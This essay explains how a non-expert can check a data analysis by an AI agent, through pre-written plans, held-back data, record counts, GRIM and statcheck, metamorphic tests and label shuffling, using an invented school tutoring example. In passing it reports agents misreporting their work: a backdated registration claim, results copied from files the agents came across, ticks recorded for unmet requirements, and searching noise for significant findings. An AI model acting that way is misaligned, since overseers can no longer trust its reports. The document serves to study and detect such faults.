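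All ten researchers in Hugie and colleagues' study inspected images to judge the agent's work, but the agent often gave them fixed plots and counts when they wanted to zoom in and compare markers. Four opened the data in napari, an image viewer that many biologists already use. One researcher did not get a working view until 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Eight had difficulty following what the agent was doing while it ran. The study recorded how people checked the work but did not measure how many errors they missed, so it is better evidence of what experts want to see than of what helps them find errors.

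Charts are popular with people who don't program, and several of Virk and Liu's participants asked for them. But charts are also products of the analysis, and they can mislead too. In Lee and colleagues' study, participants wrote down 11 false conclusions. None were copied from ChatGPT, and ten came from charts that were cluttered or otherwise badly designed. Fifty of the 178 charts had axes that cut off part of the scale, which can make a small difference look large. ChatGPT did not flag any of the 42 worst charts as a problem.

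In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an experiment in checking data-driven articles, participants often believed an AI's written conclusion and ignored the faulty chart that came with it. Participants who were less used to working with data were also more willing to leave the whole check to the AI.

Breaking an analysis into steps makes it feel easier to check, but the evidence that people find more errors is weak. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools that listed the AI's assumptions and let users edit them before the code ran. One worked through the task a step at a time, and the other set out the assumptions and the plan for the whole task first. The 18 users felt more in control and found it easier to verify results than with an ordinary chat, but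 they did not complete more tasks successfully or work any faster. All of them could program in Python, so the head teacher might benefit less, or possibly more if the list showed her a choice that a programmer would have found in the code anyway.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar idea on people checking finished answers. In an early trial, 12 participants used three displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap.

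The researchers then built an interface around the list and compared it with the agent's ordinary record of its steps, this time balancing the tasks between the two. Another 12 people judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a very small difference. They found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it than with the old one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

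The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The interface showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong. If the head teacher's agent dropped the twenty leavers but recorded that it had included every pupil who started, she would see a tick beside the instruction it had broken.

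## What can be fixed before the agent sees the data?

A plan made before the agent opens the file gives the head teacher something to check the report against. If she has already written down how many pupils there should be, she is more likely to notice that twenty are missing from the report. The plan also settles choices that the agent would otherwise make while seeing how each one changes the result.

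Scientists call this preregistration. They write down their hypotheses and methods before they collect or analyse the data, and put the dated document in a public archive. The head teacher doesn't need an archive, but she should keep a dated copy where the agent can't edit it. An email to herself would do. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), whose studies Claude designed, ran and wrote up under its author's direction, shows why. It reports that one analysis was registered a day after it was computed, in a document that claimed the registration came first.

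*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that a plan can still be useful when the data already exist, as hers do. The plan is less useful if she has already looked at the results. If she knows that the leavers did badly, she can't rule out that this affected her decision about whether to count them.

### A plan for the tutoring data

The plan can be short. Hers might read:

1. I want to know how many points a pupil at this school gains, on average, if we offer tutoring.
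2. Count all 100 pupils who started tutoring as tutored, including the 20 who left. Count the other 100 as untutored.
3. Scores run from 0 to 100. Treat anything else as missing, leave that pupil out, and tell me how many you left out of each group. Give me the lowest and highest scores you used.
4. The main result is the tutored average minus the untutored average, with its 95% range. Adjust for last year's scores only as a second analysis.
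5. Say that tutored pupils did better if the whole range is above 0. Say that any gain is too small to justify the cost if the whole range is below 3 points. Otherwise, say that the data can't settle it.
6. If something in the data makes this plan unsuitable, run it anyway, then run the version you think is better and give me both results. List every departure from the plan and every analysis you tried, including the ones you abandoned.

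The first item is the estimand and the fifth is the decision rule. She chose the 3 points by judging what would justify the cost, which the agent can't work out from the file.

An agent that follows this plan will report +2, with a range from −0.8 to +4.8, and conclude that the data can't settle the question. If it drops the leavers and gets +5, an accurate report will list 80 tutored pupils instead of the 100 she asked for. If it reads 999 as a score, the highest score in the report will be 999.

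The decision rule wouldn't catch the 999 by itself. The range around −7.3 runs from about −26 to +11.5, so she would again conclude that the data are inconclusive, which is correct but for the wrong reason. The rule does catch an overstated conclusion, such as "tutoring works" next to a range that includes zero. She should write the rule herself, because agents whose plans left out a decision rule were quick to find support when asked for it.

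The plan also helps against selective reporting. If the agent tries 100 versions and leads with the +3.8 for pupils who finished, the head teacher doesn't need to find out about the other 99, because +3.8 isn't the main result she asked for. She still needs the report to be truthful, because the plan won't help her notice if the code used 80 pupils and the report gives 100.

The choices that matter most vary a lot between questions, which makes them hard to identify in advance. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, one choice explained 88% of the variance when agents measured the trend in the gap between buying and selling prices. When they measured the trend in market efficiency, no single choice explained more than 17%. Fixing the most important choice would have removed most of the disagreement about the price gap but little of the disagreement about efficiency.

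### What plans achieve among human researchers

Among human researchers, a plan seems to reduce selective reporting only if it is detailed, and even then the evidence is limited. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. It found no evidence that preregistration in itself reduces p-hacking. Many registrations had no analysis plan, or too little detail to constrain what the researchers did once they had the data. Results from trials with a proper analysis plan were consistent with less p-hacking and less publication bias, which is the tendency for significant results to be published more easily. Researchers who write such plans may be more careful anyway, so the plans may not account for the whole difference.

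The results from psychology are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, and found no clear difference in how often results were significant or in how large the effects were. The preregistered studies had bigger samples, with an average of 960 participants against 537. Bigger samples make real effects significant more often, which could hide some reduction in p-hacking. But if the plans had prevented much exaggeration, the reported effects should also have been clearly smaller, and they weren't.

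One likely reason is that researchers often depart from their plans without telling anyone. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 studies with a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed departure, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12). Some of the departures were trivial. In brain research using EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, only 15 of 92 published papers fully kept to their registered plans, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Peter Clayson, who led that analysis, blames lack of time more than dishonesty. Fear may also play a part. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological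 research*, about 17% of psychologists who had preregistered a study said they had found that departing from the plan could damage a study's credibility.

Researchers disagree about how much detail a plan needs. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues rated 300 psychology plans for *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* and found that many lacked important details, though longer templates typically produced better plans. In *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique*, Simonsohn (2024) objects that the comparison of templates was unfair because most of the plans on the longer templates came from a contest that paid $1,000 and screened entries for detail. Simonsohn helped design the shorter template, so he has a stake in the comparison, but his objection looks sound.

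Simonsohn also took the worst-rated plan written on the short template, which had scored the equivalent of 8 out of 100, and summarised it in 49 words. That summary was enough to rule out four common kinds of p-hacking: collecting data until the result is significant, adding a control variable only when it helps, dropping one of the groups, and picking the best of several outcomes. He argues that a plan should be short because it only works if somebody reads it alongside the report.

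That is a good argument for a one-page plan, but the 49 words did not cover exclusions, which change the head teacher's result from +2 to +5. Her plan needs to include the few choices that could change her answer, even if it leaves out most others.

A plan can also be useful when researchers ignore it. *It's Ariely time* (2024) discusses a paper on pledges in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. The paper's abstract described the study as preregistered, but the statistical evidence in the paper did not come from the registered plan. Anyone who compared the paper with the plan could see that the researchers had chosen other analyses.

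### What agents do with a plan

Agents write ambitious plans and don't always stick to them. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the number of models each plan implied with the number the agent ran. Claude Code planned about 20 models per run and ran 2.6 times as many, exceeding its plan in every run. Codex ran about as many as it had planned on average, but the number it ran varied from 2 to 58. The human teams in the comparison ran 1.8 times as many as they had planned.

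The extra models may have been planned. Alizadeh and colleagues calculated the planned number by multiplying the survey questions in a plan by its measures of immigration, which gives at most 21. But 18 of Claude Code's 20 plans also proposed repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, and the calculation doesn't include those repeats. The ratio of 2.6 is therefore a reason to ask for a list of every analysis, not evidence that the agent was hiding anything. A run with only two models also departs from its plan, and a reader might be less likely to notice.

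None of Codex's 20 ordinary plans contained an explicit decision rule. Human plans often lack one too, according to the dissertation that *Preregistration in psychology* summarises.

When an agent starts from somebody else's detailed plan, its results can be fairly stable. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the human red-card teams. The agents could depart from it if they thought they had good reason, and had to fill in whatever the team had left out. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one, and the choices they filled in did not change the conclusion. But this test covered only one team's method on one dataset, and the agents may have remembered the red-card findings. The head teacher's plan is also much less detailed than a statistician's.

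A description in words always leaves something open. Alizadeh and colleagues had agents try to reproduce 72 published results on immigration and social policy. Given only the paper's methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the results and Codex for 78%, but they matched the exact numbers about 1% of the time or less. Given the original code, they could match everything except one misprint in the paper. *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* (Röseler, 2025) shows that even for a simple correlation, a plan leaves some room for p-hacking unless it includes the analysis code.

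The head teacher can't write that code, but her agent can write it before seeing any real scores. She could give it the plan, the column names and an invented spreadsheet with the same layout, and ask for a finished script. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* recommends including both a mock dataset and code in a good plan. *Why I like preregistration* (2025) says the main benefit of preregistration is that it means trying out methods on simulated data first. If the script fails on the real file, for example because a column contains "absent" where the agent expected a number, the agent has to repair it and list the repair as a departure from the plan.

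Software can enforce some of this. In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system for brain-imaging research in which a language model turns a question into a plan with fixed fields, including the number of tests allowed. Before reading any outcome data, the system locks the plan and computes a fingerprint from its contents, so any later edit can be detected. Ordinary scripts then calculate the results, and the system applies fixed rules to determine whether the finding can go into a report.

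Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims with a deliberate flaw, such as comparing patients from one scanner with healthy people from another. It wrongly supported at most 3% of them, compared with 23% to 38% for the other methods they tried. But its caution also meant that it supported at most 61% of the claims that the published literature backs. The test favoured the system because its rules check for these kinds of flaws, and the locked plan was only part of the reason for the low error rate. Locking a plan that didn't mention scanners would not have corrected the omission.

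### Keeping half of the pupils back

If the head teacher doesn't know enough to write a detailed plan, she can let the agent explore half of the data and test its finding on the other half.

She first gives every pupil a random number in the spreadsheet, sorts each group by it, and moves 50 tutored and 50 untutored pupils into a second file. The agent gets only the first file. It can try any analysis on that file, as long as it ends with one script that computes one main result. She then saves a copy of the script and has it run once, unchanged, on the second file. A fresh session of the agent can do this. Until that run, she should keep the second file where the agent can't reach it, because agents in Gao and Xiao's trial runs copied results they came across.

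This works because the agent chose its analysis without seeing the data from the pupils now used to test it. Gunsilius and colleagues ran simulations in which there was no effect to find. If each false finding in those simulations had faced a valid test on fresh data, no more than about 5% would have been significant again. Freezing the script gives no protection, however, if the script itself chooses among results, for example by fitting ten models and printing the smallest p-value.

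Testing on only half of the pupils makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pupils, so halving the number makes it √2, or about 1.4, times as large. Her standard error rises from 1.4 points to 2.0, and the range around a difference of +2 widens to between −2 and +6. If tutoring really added 4 points, the full data would give a significant result about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for half of the data. This loss would hardly matter for a company with a million customer records, but it gives a school with 200 pupils a strong reason to write a plan and use everyone's data.

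She also gets only one try with the second file. If the result disappoints her and she asks for a different analysis, that file becomes part of the search. Gunsilius and colleagues similarly point out that someone who revises a prompt after seeing results adds their own selection to the agent's.

Keeping data back won't reveal a fault that affects both halves in the same way, so an unsuitable method will usually pass. If the script drops the pupils who left, it will probably find a gain of about 5 points in each half. Whatever made some pupils sign up for tutoring also affects both halves, so this check won't reveal that either.

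Missing-value codes misread as real numbers can also pass this check. The head teacher would notice a single 999 because it can be in only one of the files, where it would push the difference down to about −17 while the other file gave something like +2. But in the immigration data, the code 999,996 for missing incomes would probably turn up in both halves.

The most dangerous codes look like ordinary values. Suppose the school entered 0 for pupils who missed the test, and that eight of the untutored pupils missed it, four in each file. If the untutored pupils who took the test still averaged 68, a script that treated the zeros as scores would put the untutored mean at 62.6. The difference would be about +7.4 in both files, with a p-value of about 0.02 in the second. Under her decision rule, she would conclude that tutored pupils did better. The plan above wouldn't catch the error, because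 0 is between 0 and 100. She would have to know how her school records absences and write it down.

### When the plan turns out to be wrong

A strict plan can stop an agent from responding to what it finds. Suppose half of the untutored pupils had sat an easier test, and the agent noticed this from a column the head teacher had forgotten. Comparing the raw averages, as her plan requires, would then be a mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that sticking rigidly to a faulty plan can lead to invalid conclusions, and that departing from a plan can improve an analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues add that specifying everything in advance would remove much of what makes agents useful.

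This is a good objection to a plan that forbids departures, but hers only requires the agent to disclose them and to report the planned result as well. One study that Claesen and colleagues checked did this properly. It excluded eight participants under a rule in its plan, then four more who had clearly ignored the instructions. The paper explained that the plan had not covered those four and that including them changed none of the results. A head teacher could follow that explanation without any statistics. If the planned and revised results differ, she at least knows which decision to think about.

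She can also let the agent adapt its analysis to the data without showing it the answer. *Addressing researcher fraud* describes a similar practice in well-run clinical trials, where staff write and check all the analysis programs before they learn which patients received the treatment.

To do the same, the head teacher would take the columns that record who had tutoring and who left, put those records in random order, and paste them back so that most pupils have somebody else's. The agent can still find the 999, the inconsistent spellings and the easier paper, and adjust its script for them. But any difference between the groups in the shuffled file is due to chance, so the agent can't tell which choices make tutoring look good. When the script is finished, she has it run on the original file, and she loses no precision because it uses all 200 pupils.

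Shuffling doesn't guarantee correct code. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychologist prepared the planned analyses on blinded data and fixed an inconsistency in the plan along the way. After seeing the real data, the researchers still found a typo in how the code labelled the types of stimulus. Shuffling can also hide problems in the link between tutoring and the scores. If the tutored pupils had sat the easier paper, the shuffled file would show that there were two kinds of paper, but not that the tutored pupils had taken the easier one.

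Some requests don't start with a plan. If the head teacher only wants to know whether the spreadsheet contains anything interesting, fixing a main comparison in advance would limit the search. She can let the agent explore freely and treat what it finds as ideas to test. For example, if tutoring seems to help mainly the pupils who had low scores last year, she can write that into a plan and test it on next year's pupils.

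## Which tests of a finished analysis need no code?

Once the agent delivers its report, the head teacher can test the result with a spreadsheet, some arithmetic and a few altered copies of her file. These tests are good at finding lost records, misread codes and numbers that contradict each other, but worse at finding an unsuitable method, because a bad method coded correctly still produces consistent numbers. Economists have tried one of the tests, shuffling the group labels, on AI agents. But nobody seems to have tested whether any of them help people who can't program find more faults in an agent's work, so most of the evidence comes from researchers checking other researchers' work and from software engineering.

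### Counting the records

Reconciliation means accounting for every record between the original file and the result. The head teacher asks the agent for a count at each step, split by group, and for a copy of the final data as a spreadsheet so that she can count the rows herself. If the agent had dropped the leavers, she would see this:

| Step | Tutored | Untutored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original file | 100 | 100 | 200 |
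| Has a score from 0 to 100 | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| Used for the main result | 80 | 99 | 179 |

She knows that 199 pupils have scores, so the agent needs to explain its total of 179. It would also need to explain a total of 200, because one pupil has no score. The count for each group matters because mistakes can cancel out in the total. An analysis that lost five untutored pupils and counted five tutored ones twice would still have a total of 199.

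Next she checks each column's range by sorting it and looking at both ends, where she would find the 999. Then she recomputes one headline figure. In most spreadsheet programs she can filter the sheet to show only the tutored pupils, select their scores and read the average at the bottom of the window. Doing this for both groups gives averages of 70 and 68, a difference of +2.

The order of these steps matters. If she takes the averages before she checks the ranges, she will include the 999. She will then get 77.3 for the untutored pupils, as the agent did, and her result will seem to confirm its mistake.

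She can't easily recompute a difference that the agent has adjusted for last year's scores, but she can ask for the unadjusted difference and check that. An adjusted difference of +1.4 would be unsurprising next to an unadjusted +2, because the tutored pupils started slightly ahead, but an adjusted +9 would be very odd.

Counting rows would have caught both faulty merges that Yan and colleagues found in their benchmark runs. One turned five rows into 25, and the other lost a year of data. A row count won't catch a merge that keeps the right number of rows but attaches the wrong information to them. Gunsilius and colleagues had to rebuild an immigration file because it put people in the wrong countries, but its count of respondents could have looked normal.

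The head teacher can look for that kind of fault by comparing some randomly chosen pupils' rows in the final data with the original records. If the merge has shifted everybody by one row, the first pupil she checks will probably reveal it. If it has damaged only one row in ten, she has a 41% chance of finding a damaged row by checking five pupils (1 − 0.9⁵) and an 88% chance by checking twenty.

A gap in the counts is a reason to ask why records are missing, but false alarms are common because records can drop out for good reasons. The immigration survey didn't ask about housing in 1985, so any analysis of housing has fewer respondents than an analysis of pensions. A pupil who joined the school this year has no score from last year and can't be included in an analysis that adjusts for it.

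The closest evidence about non-specialists is still the link that Ochoa, Huang and Shao found between checks of this kind and higher scores.

### Redoing the arithmetic

Some reported numbers are impossible whatever the data were. Suppose 17 people rate a course in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a report gives the average as 3.49. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 59 gives an average of 3.47 and a total of 60 gives 3.53, so no set of 17 ratings can average 3.49.

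Nick Brown and James Heathers turned this observation into a test called GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. In *The GRIM Test*, they applied it to a sample of 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 contained numbers they could test, but 36 of those had at least one mean that appeared impossible, and 16 had several.

The head teacher can do the test on a calculator. She multiplies the mean by the number of pupils, rounds the result to a whole number, divides that by the number of pupils and checks whether she gets the reported mean. If the rounding was close, she also tries the whole numbers on both sides. Suppose the agent reports that the 20 leavers averaged 58.37. Multiplying by 20 gives 1,167.4, but a total of 1,167 would give an average of 58.35, and 1,168 would give 58.40. Nineteen pupils with a total of 1,109 would average 58.37, so the code may have left out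 one of the leavers.

GRIM is much less useful for her larger groups. With 100 pupils, every mean with two decimal places is possible, so the test can't catch an error. She could ask for three decimal places, which would extend the test to groups of up to about a thousand. GRIM also works only for whole-number data, so half marks or weighted averages would cause false alarms. As Allard points out, it applies only to means, not standard deviations, though Jordan Anaya found a related technique a few months later.

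A program called statcheck does something similar for p-values. It searches an article for a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and the reported p-value, then recalculates the p-value from the first two. In the head teacher's case, the test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are the number of pupils minus two.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and extracted about 258,000 p-values. Half of the articles with usable results had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. In one in eight, the mismatch was serious enough to change whether the result counted as significant. These serious errors were more common among results reported as significant, perhaps because people are less inclined to double-check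 results they like.

The program reads only results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, and it usually skips tables. In 49 articles, it found 67.5% of the results that a search by hand found. An agent's report for a head teacher is unlikely to follow that format, but she can do the same calculation with one spreadsheet formula. For a difference of 2, a standard error of 1.4 and 199 pupils, the formula is =T.DIST.2T(2/1.4, 197).

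The formula gives a p-value of 0.15 and the report gives 0.16, a difference that rounding explains. A standard error printed as 1.4 could be anything from 1.35 to 1.45, which allows p-values from about 0.14 to 0.17. Statcheck makes a similar allowance for rounding. If the agent had written 0.016 by mistake, rounding would not explain it.

Corrections for multiple tests can also cause false alarms, possibly more often with agents than with psychologists. Analysts who run many tests sometimes raise the p-values to compensate, and a corrected p-value no longer matches its test statistic. Statcheck does not account for this, which hardly mattered for Nuijten and colleagues because only 96 of their articles mentioned the best-known correction. But in the no-effect simulations of Gunsilius and colleagues, three of the four agents corrected nearly all of their significant main findings. On the fast-food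 data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The head teacher should therefore ask for the uncorrected p-value and recalculate that.

GRIM and statcheck both check whether a report is internally consistent. Psychologists often copy numbers into a manuscript by hand, and an agent may not, so the high error rates in journals are a poor guide to how often the tests would find errors in an agent's report. A mean calculated by code is always possible for the pupils included in the calculation. With agents, the tests are mainly useful for catching invented numbers, wrong counts and mistakes in the write-up. They don't catch the faults in the tutoring data, because the +5 (standard error 1.3) and the −7.3 (standard error 9.4) both have p-values that match.

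### Changing the data and predicting the result

The head teacher can test the analysis without knowing the true effect of tutoring, because she knows how the result should respond to certain changes in the data. If she adds 10 points to every tutored pupil's score in a copy of the file, the difference between the groups must rise by exactly 10. If she swaps the "tutored" and "untutored" labels, the difference must keep its size but change its sign. If she reorders the rows, the result must stay the same.

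She gives each altered copy and the script to a fresh session of the agent, and asks it to run the script unchanged and report the main result. She shouldn't say what result she expects. She also shouldn't ask for a new analysis, because the agent might make different choices, and she wouldn't know whether those choices or her alteration had changed the result.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed it for programs whose output nobody can practically check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether a route of length 34 from c to a is the shortest. But if the connections work in both directions, the shortest route from a to c must have the same length. Running a faulty program in both directions exposed the fault without anyone working out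 the right answer. In another example, which is close to the reordering test, swapping two equations in a system must not change the solution.

A metamorphic relation is a rule that connects a change in the data to a change in the result. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that people choose these relations by hand, which requires a deep understanding of the program. That would be a problem for the head teacher if the agent had fitted a complicated model, but the relations are fairly obvious for a difference between two averages. They also hold if the agent adjusts for last year's scores with an ordinary linear model, so +1.4 must still become +11.4.

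Adding the 10 points reveals whether the script has swapped the two groups. If it had, the result would fall from −2 to −12 instead of rising to +8.

Any change that should alter the result can also expose made-up numbers or a script that reads an old copy of the data, because in either case the result will stay the same. The reordering test finds scripts that depend on row position, such as one that pastes last year's scores next to this year's without matching the names. To catch that, she needs to reorder only one of the two files, because if she sorts both the same way, the rows will still line up and the script will pass.

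All three tests miss the faults in the tutoring data, however.

| Version of the analysis | Original result | 10 points added to tutored pupils | Labels swapped | Rows reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +12 | −2 | +2 |
| Drops the leavers | +5 | +15 | −5 | +5 |
| Reads 999 as a score | −7.3 | +2.7 | +7.3 | −7.3 |

Each row comes out as expected because the script drops the same twenty leavers every time, so the result is wrong by the same amount before and after each change. The tests would catch the error only if the script dropped just the leavers labelled as tutored. After the swap, those twenty pupils would be labelled as untutored, so the script would keep them and the result would be −2 instead of −5.

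*Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) points out that a broken relation very probably indicates a fault, but that a program can satisfy every relation and still be faulty. The head teacher can do better by designing a test for a specific error she is worried about. If she adds 10 points to the leavers' scores only, the tutored mean should rise by 2 points (20 × 10 / 100) and the difference should rise from +2 to +4. If the script has dropped the leavers, the difference will stay at +5. To check how the script handles the missing score, she can replace the 999 with a blank cell. A correct script will still give +2, while the result from a script that had read 999 as a score will change from −7.3 to +2.

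These targeted tests are more powerful because they use what she knows about her pupils. But she has to suspect a problem with the leavers before she can test for it, and at that point she could just count the rows. The tests are most useful for checking the agent's own counts. An agent can write that it used 199 pupils when it used 179, but it would find it harder to explain why the leavers' scores don't affect the result.

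A correct script can also fail this test. The head teacher's plan treats any score above 100 as missing. If two tutored pupils scored 95 and 97, adding 10 points will make the script treat their scores as missing, and the difference will rise by about 9.5 instead of 10. She can avoid this by subtracting 10 points instead, as long as nobody scored below 10. Methods that use random numbers may also give slightly different results each time they run on the same file.

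Metamorphic testing has been in use for decades, but its track record comes from programmers testing software. Nobody knows how well a non-programmer, such as a head teacher, would do with it.

### Shuffling the labels

If the agent searched for a good result, the counts and arithmetic won't show it, and the final script will still respond correctly to every change. The head teacher can test for such a search by giving the agent data in which there is nothing to find.

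She makes 20 copies of her file. In each one she shuffles the column that records who had tutoring, so that chance alone decides which pupils are marked as tutored. She gives each copy to a fresh session of the agent with her original request, word for word, and doesn't mention the shuffling. Then she counts how many of the 20 reports present a significant main result, in either direction.

If each copy has a 5% chance of giving a false positive, she should expect about one false positive in total. She might easily get none (36% of the time) or two (19%). The chance of five or more is only about 0.3%, so if that happens, something is producing significant results from data that contain no effect.

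Gunsilius and colleagues did almost exactly this with data from three published studies: a workplace wellness programme, a scheme that gave mothers financial information and a survey about ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment labels in the first two and invented a treatment for the third. They also removed names and changed dates so that the agent wouldn't recognise the studies. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97.1% of 102 runs.

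That figure doesn't predict what will happen in the head teacher's case, because that agent was asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and could choose among many outcomes, while she has one outcome and a specific question. If she also gives her agent a detailed plan, it will have much less room to search for a finding, and the test will mainly show whether it followed the plan.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes a quicker version of the test. He gave Claude Code a file of random numbers describing 100 imaginary people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When he asked whether this was robust given how many comparisons it had made, the agent counted about 25 tests and withdrew the finding. A new session then reported that women had twice as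 many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001.

The first session had reported its result as the strongest in the file, so it must have missed this comparison or one of the two sessions made an error. Asking "are you sure?" takes almost no effort, and it worked here. But Kucharski didn't try it on a real effect, and an agent that withdraws its findings whenever someone questions them would withdraw true ones too.

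The agent has to repeat the whole task on every shuffled copy. Running only its final script would save time, but it would miss the search, which happens before the script is final. A finished script contains one fixed analysis, which gives a false positive about 5% of the time, however the agent chose it. Gunsilius and colleagues checked this on their simulated data. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the datasets with no effect, but when they ran its finished scripts on new datasets of the same kind, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant.

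Running the script alone is still useful for finding standard errors that are too small. If a faulty merge inside the script had entered every pupil four times, the standard error would be half what it should be, and about a third of the shuffled copies would give a significant result.

Twenty copies reveal heavy searching more reliably than moderate searching. If the agent tests six unrelated outcomes and reports the best, it will find a significant result in about 26% of the copies, and the head teacher will see five or more such results about 62% of the time. If it finds one in 54% of the copies, the lowest rate among the four agents in the no-effect simulations, she will almost certainly see at least five. A count of two or three therefore doesn't rule out moderate searching.

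She can also use the 20 runs to check whether her real result stands out. If tutoring had nothing to do with the scores, the real file would be another random arrangement of the labels, and its p-value would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21. It would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 4.8%, of being the smallest. This holds even if the agent searches, because it searches in every copy, but only if she made the same request each time and the first run had no extra help.

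Shuffling is valid only if the labels could just as well have gone to other pupils. Suppose the school had given tutoring to whole classes. Pupils in the same class have the same teacher and tend to get similar scores, so one good teacher could produce a difference between the groups. If the head teacher shuffled the labels pupil by pupil, she would spread each class across both groups and remove that problem from the copies. The agent would pass the test, even though its p-value for the real file could be far too small. She would have to shuffle the labels class by class. Monthly sales figures cause a similar difficulty, because each month resembles the one before.

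Related columns have to change together. If the file records how many sessions each pupil attended, a pupil whose label has changed to "untutored" can't still be listed as attending twelve. Any notes that the head teacher supplies must also fit both the copies and the original. In early trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, the agents noticed that the notes describing the data didn't match the altered file and spent part of their time trying to work out why.

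The test doesn't detect most of the other faults. If the agent always drops the leavers, it will drop twenty pupils from each shuffled copy, but their absence won't favour either group, so the number of significant results will be about normal. If it reads 999 as a score, the huge standard error will make significant results rarer than usual. Shuffling also breaks any link between tutoring and the kind of pupil who signs up for it, so a result from the real file that stands out from the copies could still be due to who signed up.

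Shuffling labels costs more than the other tests, but not much more. Miao and colleagues reported $1.68 and 15 minutes for each of their much longer analyses. At that rate, 20 runs in a row would cost about $34 and take five hours. Shuffling uses all the data, unlike holding back half of the pupils. It also shows whether the agent would find an effect in noise, while repeated runs on the real file show only how much its answer varies.

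### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

A well-known spreadsheet error in economics is a good case for trying out these tests, because critics later worked out how much each fault contributed to the result. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a study of 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They reported that economies grew by about 3% to 4% a year on average when public debt was below 90% of national income, but shrank by 0.1% a year when it was higher. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the result to argue for cutting public spending.

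Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's numbers and couldn't. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), one of his teachers at first assumed Herndon was wrong and spent about a month pushing him to check. The public data didn't specify which years and series the study had used. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet, which showed why he couldn't reproduce their numbers.

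*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) describes three problems in Reinhart and Rogoff's analysis. The formula for the average covered lines 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff had also excluded the early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without saying so. They had given each country equal weight, however many years it had spent with high debt, so New Zealand's single remaining year, in which its economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

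Counting records would have exposed both the formula, which averaged only 15 of the 20 countries listed, and the undisclosed exclusions. The data contain 110 cases of a country having high debt in a given year. The chosen exclusions reduced these to 96, and the formula reduced them further to 71.

Reordering the rows would also have exposed the error. If someone had sorted the countries in reverse order, the formula would have left out Britain and the United States and included Belgium. By my calculation from the country averages in Herndon and colleagues' paper, the result would have changed from −0.1% to about +0.3%. That is a small change, but sorting a list shouldn't change its average at all.

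Adding one point to Belgium's growth rate alone would have revealed the error, because the average wouldn't have changed. Adding a point to every country's rate would have missed it, since the average of the countries that were included would still have risen by one point. GRIM wouldn't have helped because growth rates aren't whole numbers, and statcheck wouldn't have helped because the main result was a plain average without a p-value. Shuffling the debt levels between individual years would have been invalid, because Greece's 19 high-debt years were consecutive and each was similar to the one before.

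A range check would have turned up some strange values unrelated to the faulty formula. Austria's economy grew by 27.3% in 1948, and Portugal's debt jumped by 25 percentage points in the year its figures switched from escudos to euros. Someone would have had to look into both.

The formula caused little of the error, though it is the best-known part of the story. The World Economic Forum's guide attributes the −0.1% to it, but the figures from Herndon and colleagues contradict this.

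| What the calculation contains | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All the data, with every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| The formula error only | 1.9% |
| The chosen exclusions and equal weight for each country | 0.3% |
| Both of those choices and the formula error | 0.0% |
| All of the above and a number copied wrongly | −0.1% |

The formula error alone lowers the average by 0.3 percentage points, while the two choices together lower it by 1.9. Counting the records would have revealed the exclusions. None of the tests would have caught the weighting, because the spreadsheet applied it as its makers intended.

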